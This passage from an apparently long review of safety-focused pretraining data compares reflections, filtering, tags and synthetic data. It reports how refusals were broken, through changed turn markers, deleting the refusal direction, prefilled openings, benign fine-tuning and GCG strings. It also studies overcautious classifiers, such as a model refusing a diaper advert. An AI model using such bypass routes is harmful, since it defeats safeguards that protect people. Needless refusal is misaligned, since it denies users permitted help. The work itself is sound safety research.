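| Change to the recipe | Effect compared with the standard recipe |
|---|---|
| Third-person reflections, or plain summaries | Little better than an ordinary model at following the constitution |
| No training on the text of harmful documents, only on the reflections | Little better than an ordinary model at following the constitution |
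| Reflections at the end of the document | Clearly worse on the constitution, slightly better on the dilemmas |
| Reasons for refusing added to the reflections | Better on the dilemmas, worse on the constitution and on jailbreaks |

The result for summaries suggests that the benefit doesn't come merely from extra clean text by a strong model. In the second row, where the harmful text was masked, reflections helped less when the model had not also trained on the page they discuss. This is harder to explain, because earlier experiments by Wang's group found that a model could still learn to recognize toxicity when toxic tokens were masked. A model may learn more from a comment on an insult if it has had to predict the insult, but the ablation doesn't test this.

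#### Attaching the assistant to the character

Minder and colleagues use "binding" for the link between the character in the reflections and the later assistant persona. The early model's special advantage on the dilemmas depended on binding, and it went away when they used the same post-training prompts with ordinary answers. Li's group found much the same with one-word verdicts, which had no effect until post-training continued them. Adding comments to harmful pages is evidently not enough by itself.

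When binding works, it also carries over to the assistant things that post-training never mentioned. The group removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, trained the models on the rest, and asked questions that called for that article. The ordinary model, which had never seen the article, never cited it. The early model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, so some of what it learned from the reflections had reached the assistant directly.

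The binding is easy to damage, at least for refusals. Using a different marker at the start of the assistant's turn during evaluation, or deleting the internal direction that produces refusals, broke refusals in all the models. Refusals dropped most in the models with reflections. Further training on 60,000 chemistry lessons raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. The models with reflections also gave worse answers to the dilemmas, but their answers were still better than the other models'.

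Mixing 3,000 of the original safety conversations into the chemistry lessons brought the success rate back to about 2% for every model, including the ordinary one. This takes little extra training and works however the model was pretrained. A company that does its own fine-tuning therefore has less reason to pretrain with reflections as a defence against jailbreaks, though no less reason to do it as a way of shaping values.

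### When to start

Minder's group compared reflections throughout pretraining with reflections at the very end. Sam and colleagues varied the starting point, adding SafeLM's lessons, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. The 20% and 60% starts left 480 billion and 240 billion tokens for the mixture that includes these interventions.

They ran the whole series twice, with and without the tags, and tested the tagged models with SafeBeam as well as with ordinary sampling. The best starting point depended on how the model wrote its answers:

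| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on GSM8K | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies entirely on the tag's probability, so it makes sense that it works best when the model is trained to predict tags from the beginning. This explanation also fits the group's tests on internal activations, where starting early made a clear difference only in models trained with tags.

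The results for GCG, which optimizes attack strings, don't fit this explanation. With SafeBeam, the models that started training with tags at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks far better than the one that started at 0%, even though that model had the most practice with tags. The researchers also found this surprising. Perhaps an attack string that works also lowers the model's tag probability, and training with tags from the beginning makes that easier, but this is only a guess.

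SafeBeam also made the models a little more cautious. With it, models refused more harmless requests the earlier the interventions started, although more of the remaining answers were helpful. Some of these refusals come from a rule that stops the output if the model produces the tag itself. In a real service, the software would replace the stopped output with a standard refusal.

For ordinary sampling, the group averaged five sets of samples, and the error bars show how much these sets vary. They don't measure how much a second pretraining run with the same schedule would have differed, and that variation could easily explain the gap between 20% and 60%. Broad differences, such as SafeBeam working better with an early start in three tests out of four, are more reliable than differences between neighbouring columns.

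Sam and colleagues recommend starting at the beginning of training if the developer will decode with SafeBeam. For ordinary sampling, they recommend letting the model read safe general text first and starting partway through. Of the three starting points, 20% is the most sensible default for ordinary sampling, because it is among the best at every stage from base model to fine-tuned model.

That advice doesn't quite fit Minder's results, where reflections from the first token improved the models' values most. However, Minder's late model spent most of pretraining on unfiltered pages before the interventions began, while Sam's models spent the early part on safe ones. Sam's group measured refusals and attacks but not values, and Minder's group didn't try a start at 20%. A delayed start may therefore have a drawback that neither group measured.

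## Which real harms the data misses

Even well-timed lessons and warnings can teach a model only about the harms they cover. The quarrel about the bins is an easy case because anyone can see the insult. A letter offering a pensioner 11% a year from a fund that doesn't exist contains no rude words, so a search for unsafe pages could easily mistake it for ordinary business prose.

### Harm in polite language

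The makers of C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which was first made to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages into groups with similar vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The list also misses abuse that avoids the listed words, such as innuendo. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text this way.

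Tan and colleagues used a curse-word list to collect bad pages rather than remove them, so the harm it misses matters more than the harmless pages it lets in. If the list misses scam pages, the model gets no training in responding to scams.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied text that such filters don't flag. They ran two word lists and two toxicity classifiers on web sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. They then gave the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters to three guardrails, models that label text as safe or unsafe for chat services. The guardrails labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 of these sentences unsafe. About two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for privacy or intellectual property, and Qwen3Guard's most common category was non-violent crime. None of the four filters was designed to detect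 these categories.

It is less clear how much of this text was harmful. Two annotators read 500 sentences from the same study and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. If that rate held for the unflagged sentences, about 340 to 940 of the 257,210 would deserve removal. The true number could be higher, because the annotated sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Fraud is also hard to detect in single sentences, since one line of the pensioner's letter looks much like a line from an honest bank. The audit therefore shows that the filters miss whole categories of harm, but it doesn't show how common those harms are.

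SafeLM's rubric handles this problem better because it covers financial and medical advice as well as slurs. But the scorer can only penalize what the page shows and can't check whether a fund exists. A calm article claiming that apricot kernels cure cancer might score 2 for medical advice. The recipe would then rewrite it as a lesson for schoolchildren, with instructions to keep the page's main ideas, so the false cure would survive unless a fairly small Llama model recognized it as false.

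Tan's results also suggest that this kind of safety training doesn't cover bad advice, since the model with the safest continuations became less factual. Such a model may be more polite to a patient but slightly more likely to mislead them.

Manipulation can be too gradual to show within a single training example. A man might spend months persuading his wife that her friends dislike her, in messages that all sound affectionate. Tan's examples replace about 95 words at a time, and a judge would see no reason to replace most 95-word stretches of those messages.

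### Whose writing the filters flag

A filter can also flag people for how they write or who they are. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets to guess which variety of English each C4 page was written in. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the group found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

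In C4, those pages disappeared. In a dataset of hostile openings, the same bias would make them pile up. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, their term for the same variety. They estimated that it made up 0.18% of the documents in the second version of RedPajama, which its makers released for experiments with filtering and which best fits Tan's description. If Tan's filter had the same bias as C4's list, the share among the selected pages would be

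$$\frac{0.0018 \times 0.42}{0.0018 \times 0.42 + 0.9982 \times 0.062} \approx 1.2\%$$

or roughly 3,100 of the 257,154 training samples. That is nearly seven times the variety's share of the corpus. The real figure could be quite different, since Tan's filter is stricter than C4's list.

The 0.18% figure is unreliable. Three native speakers checked texts from C4 that the classifier had picked out, and found features of the variety in fewer than half of them, and in only 23% of those about which the classifier was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms and the names of rappers. Deas and colleagues judged that more than a quarter of the C4 texts that did use the variety might be unsuitable for a model to imitate and might reinforce stereotypes. Much of what a model learns about how Black Americans write could therefore come from song lyrics and mockery, and the safety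 data could then teach it that this kind of writing needs a more respectable ending.

None of the studies above measured whether rewriting has that effect, but an older kind of detoxification had a similar one. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested PPLM, a method that uses a classifier to steer a model away from toxic text as it writes. On harmless tweets, the model's perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 for White-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap, until perplexity on African American English was more than 400 times that on White-aligned English. PPLM doesn't change the training data, so these numbers don't carry over to rewritten endings, but a safety judge with the same prejudice would tend to widen the same gap.

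The choice of filter matters a great deal. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web text that names real people and grouped those people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes ethnic minorities in Western countries. The table gives the share of text that five of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
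|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Profanity checker | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to a reference web corpus | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The profanity checker removed text about Western women about four times as often as text about Western men, while the Perspective API treated the groups almost equally. The last filter, which is meant to measure quality rather than harm, removed far more text than the others and removed text about men at a higher rate than text about women. A developer who checks only the toxicity filter for bias may therefore miss the larger source of it.

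Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged in the 2026 audit, Qwen3Guard called 68.3% of those about transgender people unsafe, compared with 43.6% of those about cisgender people. These shares don't measure how often ordinary sentences about transgender people get flagged. The difference still matters for reflections, because a smaller version of Qwen3Guard labelled the pretraining text for Li's group. If the smaller version has the same bias, their model may learn to break off more often when the subject is a transgender person.

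Tan's rewriter copies any text it classifies as safe, but this protects a harmless page in African American English only if neither the rewriter nor the safety judge shares the filter's bias. A developer could check the judge for this bias before training by running it on harmless texts in several varieties of English and comparing the false alarm rates. Stranisci and Hardmeier found one precedent among the model reports they surveyed. Dolma's developers had tested the corpus's toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

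### Abuse that a model wrote

Several steps in these recipes rely on harmful text written by models, including the requests in RefuseWeb, the spoiled endings that trained Tan's quality judge, and the ToxiGen statements that helped train SafeLM's classifier. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (Johansson, Bright and colleagues, 2024), a review of the use of such material for the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, distinguishes fidelity (how closely synthetic data resembles real data) from flexibility (how much variety it can supply).

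RefuseWeb probably covers a wide variety of subjects, because each request starts from a different web page. Its requests are less likely to resemble those that real users write. Someone who wants to humiliate their neighbours may type "make it sting lol" under a photo of the neighbours' bins, whereas a model that writes requests for a dataset tends to spell out the harm in full sentences.

Generating more synthetic examples from a dataset also doesn't capture changes that happen after it was collected, as Johansson and colleagues point out. Fraud, for example, changes quickly. A thousand variations on an old parcel-delivery scam won't include a new scam that appeared last month, but a fresh crawl of the web might. This is an advantage of starting from real pages.

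The review also warns that a model that generates data can pass on its biases, and it notes growing concern that models get worse when they train even partly on synthetic text. It therefore recommends recording where every synthetic example came from, so that developers can avoid long chains in which synthetic data produces more synthetic data. Tan's method could lead to such a chain, because its central idea is to use a finished model to help pretrain the next one. SafeLM's benchmark scores held up with SafeWeb in the mixture, but that tested only one round of synthetic data. After three or four rounds, Llama's blind spots could become harder to trace.

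The evidence on how well classifiers handle machine-written harm is thin. In tests by Li and colleagues, SafeLM's classifier caught 86.1% of harmful requests but only 70.2% of the answers, which were largely machine-written. Machine-written prose might be harder for it to recognize, or answers to requests may look less like the web pages it was built for. Its scores can't show which explanation is right, because it learned from both human-written and machine-written abuse. A better test would train one classifier on abuse written by people and another on abuse written by a model, with the same subjects and number of examples, then try both on new posts from real forums.

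Training data doesn't always need to be realistic, however. Qi's group made prefilling attacks much less successful by training on spliced answers that nobody would write. Synthetic data also spares people from long hours of reading abuse. For hostile openings, Tan's method avoids much of the realism problem by keeping the human-written text and synthesizing only the better ending.

### Harmless facts that combine

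Even a perfect filter could leave a model with the means to do harm. "Mixing bleach with ammonia gives off toxic gas" is a useful safety warning, but it also tells people how to make toxic gas. Li and colleagues built an artificial medical world, MedSafetyWorld, to test whether a model would make this kind of inference by itself.

The world contains 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health outcomes, some of them harmful. Each link between the two says that a drug, or a pair of drugs taken together, leads to an outcome. Software turns the links into sentences using a large set of templates. There are four kinds of statement:

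| | Safe outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, from drug to outcome | "Drug A lowers blood pressure" | "Drug B leads to heart failure" |
| Reverse, from outcome to drug | "Lower blood pressure can come from drug A" | "Heart failure can come from drug B" |

A statement about a harmful outcome, such as heart failure, counts as unsafe only in its reverse form, because that form explains how to cause the outcome. The forward form counts as harmless because patients need to know about side effects.

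The group trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens, in five settings. The baseline kept all four kinds of statement. Filtering removed the unsafe reverse statements. A stricter filter also removed the forward statements about harmful outcomes, so no harmful outcomes appeared. Rewriting kept the unsafe statements but used a template that described causing the outcome as dangerous behaviour. The last setting, which is the method Li's group proposes, added regular safety verdicts to the filtered data.

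After post-training, every model refused direct requests for a way to cause harm. The group then tried to get past the refusals, either by supplying the first word or token of an answer or by fine-tuning the model on harmless questions about the same world. An attack succeeded if the model named a correct drug.

| Setting | Success with a supplied opening | Success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
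| Filtering | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Stricter filtering | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Filtering with safety verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model's 30.6% can't be luck, because with 20,000 single-drug links spread over 1,500 outcomes, a random guess from 10,000 drugs would be right about once in 750 tries. The model had read that drug B leads to heart failure and had seen many safe statements in both directions, so it could infer the missing direction. It may also have learned from sentences in the corpus that mention a drug and its outcome together without saying that one causes the other, since the construction rules don't appear to exclude harmful outcomes from these.

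Rewriting did worse than filtering, probably because the rewritten statements still linked the drug to the harm. For example, "using drug B to cause heart failure is dangerous" calls the act dangerous but still names the drug that causes it. SafeWeb's lessons follow a more careful prompt, but it also requires the page's main ideas. Keeping those ideas is the goal for a page about lynching, but for a page about poisoning somebody, the main idea may be the poison, and the lesson could repeat it.

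Stricter filtering stopped both attacks but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li's group takes this as a sign that the model had too little data left to answer safe questions well. Most of the drop has a simpler explanation. The test includes questions about which harmful outcome a drug leads to, and the stricter filter had deleted those facts. If these questions make up a third of the test, and the model got them all wrong but did as well as before on the rest, it would score about 49%. The loss is still real, since a pharmacist who asks about side effects would get bad answers, but deleting the dangerous facts may not have damaged everything else the model knew.

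The safety verdicts did best overall, with 75.0% accuracy on legitimate questions. They also held up better in a harder version of the world, where each drug changes something in the body and a pair of these changes produces the outcome. In that version, 64.2% of attacks with the more effective opening succeeded when the verdicts appeared only in post-training. Adding them to pretraining cut this to 16.8%.

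These results call for some caution because the researchers designed both the world and the method that performs best in it. Their paper also describes the benign fine-tuning data in two ways, as safe questions that go from outcome to drug and as drugs paired with their outcomes. If the first description is right, fine-tuning gave the model practice at the step the attack needs, which would make the 43.2% and 62.0% less surprising.

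The world also makes filtering difficult by repeating each link between a drug and an outcome in about 1,400 differently worded sentences, which gives the model many chances to learn it thoroughly. These links are like the widespread warning about bleach, not a rare laboratory procedure that a handful of documents describe.

### What a model says and what it knows

It helps to separate two things that both have to happen before a model gives a harmful answer:

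$$P(\text{useful harmful answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies})$$

Training on refusals, lessons and decent endings to forum threads mostly makes a model less likely to comply with harmful requests, but doesn't reduce its ability to answer them. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests and can correctly answer 40% of them. It gives a useful harmful answer 0.4% of the time. If an attacker supplies the first words of the answer and the model always continues, the figure rises to 40%, even though the model is the same.

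Deleting documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology text, addresses the second factor, but a user can still paste the missing facts back in. MedSafetyWorld suggests that deleting the pages that state a dangerous answer may also not be enough if harmless pages state the same fact in another form. A developer would have to decide whether to delete those pages as well, which would make the model less useful to the pharmacist.

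The two factors also affect how to read an attack success rate. For real requests, the judge that Li and colleagues used counted vague or very short answers, and any sign of willingness to help, as successful attacks. In one of their examples, SafeLM received the opening of an answer about tax evasion and continued with a numbered plan. The plan involved offshore accounts and recommended consulting a qualified accountant to stay within the law. This counts as a successful attack, but a tax evader would learn little from it. MedSafetyWorld's standard is stricter, because a program checks whether the drug is right.

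A high attack success rate in a small model may therefore mostly measure how readily it complies with harmful requests. The same rate would be more worrying in a much larger model, which has learned more. The models in these experiments had at most a few billion parameters, so the results can't show whether training on safe endings to web pages still helps when a model has learned a great deal of chemistry.

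### When the same words help and harm

Many sentences are harmful in some contexts and useful in others. Suppose someone writes to a helpline that they have given away their dog and feel calm for the first time in months. No filter in this report would flag the message, but a trained volunteer might recognize it as a warning sign of suicide. A safety check that reads only the reply would pass "That's lovely, I'm glad you're feeling better" but might fail "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", which a crisis volunteer would want to ask.

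The annotators in the 2026 audit saw milder cases of this problem. Stranisci and colleagues asked them to weigh the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it. One sentence described how a doctor scrapes a wart to look for tiny blood clots. The Dolma toxicity classifier flagged it, and Qwen3Guard labeled it "controversial", but an annotator wanted to keep it for people with the condition. The researchers counted 76 sentences worth keeping as practical information, 54 as political viewpoints and 16 as first-person testimony.

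People disagree about these cases too. The two annotators gave the same answer on 85% of sentences, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.46, where 1 is perfect). Among advertisements for sex work, the researchers recorded 41 sentences as objectifying sex workers and 22 as worth keeping because they made sex workers visible. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators, both linguistics students, can't represent everyone who might read a page, so the 91.3% figure above is better treated as a sign that the guardrails are too strict than as a measurement of how strict they are.

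Historical text causes a different problem, because an honest account has to include the views of people who were wrong. In their experiment with added hints, Li and colleagues give an example from an old report of a debate about war with Native Americans. The classifier labelled one passage "Controversial: Unethical Acts", and the hint for a later passage began "Show how a savage's lack of society erodes justice". The report attributes that opinion to one side of the debate, but the hint turns it into an instruction, and the model trains on both the report and the hint.

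Classifiers make similar mistakes with single words. In Li's tests, SafeLM's released classifier flagged about 37% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 15% for the small Qwen3Guard. SafeLM itself refused to help advertise a more comfortable diaper, partly on the grounds that it was for children. The model had presumably learned in training to associate children and advertising with danger.

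Judging the continuation together with the opening would show why the question about suicide is appropriate. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is also a good idea, since its developers meant it for text whose safety depends on context or policy. A developer could leave such passages out of the safety data and train on them as ordinary text, or ask people to label a sample. Neither would help when the passage doesn't include the context. A description of how a burglar opens a window might come from a novel, a police leaflet or a guide for burglars, and a 128-token passage may not show which.

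### Harm through actions

Language models increasingly work as agents, which send emails, edit files and spend money through software tools. Web pages describe such actions but contain few step-by-step records of them. Suppose the council gives an agent access to its email and asks it to settle the dispute about the bins. The third poster emails to ask who lives at number 14, and the agent looks up the family's names and telephone number and sends them. Its message might read, "Thanks for getting in touch, here are the details you asked for." A rewriter would have no reason to change the message, because the harm comes from sending the family's details to that poster.

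In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built training data for this kind of harm with a method that resembles Tan's. They argue that real unsafe runs by agents are too rare to train on, so they use a model to invent a task, plan a series of tool calls and mark one as the first unsafe action. Software keeps everything before that action and generates two other endings: the agent declines, or it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. A separate harmless task uses the same tools, so that a model trained on the data doesn't learn to treat an email tool, for example, as a sign of danger. The data trains a monitor with 4 billion parameters, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. The monitor judged whole runs correctly 83.0% of the time on three tests, compared with 46.5% for Llama Guard 3. In two simulated workplaces, it cut successful attacks by 77.3% and lowered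 the agent's completion of ordinary tasks by 2.8 points. On another test, AgentHarm, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. The tasks, the tools' replies and most of the labels are synthetic, so the monitor may miss dangers that the model didn't include when it invented them. Training the monitor also doesn't change the agent itself, so an agent that runs without the monitor gets no benefit from the data.
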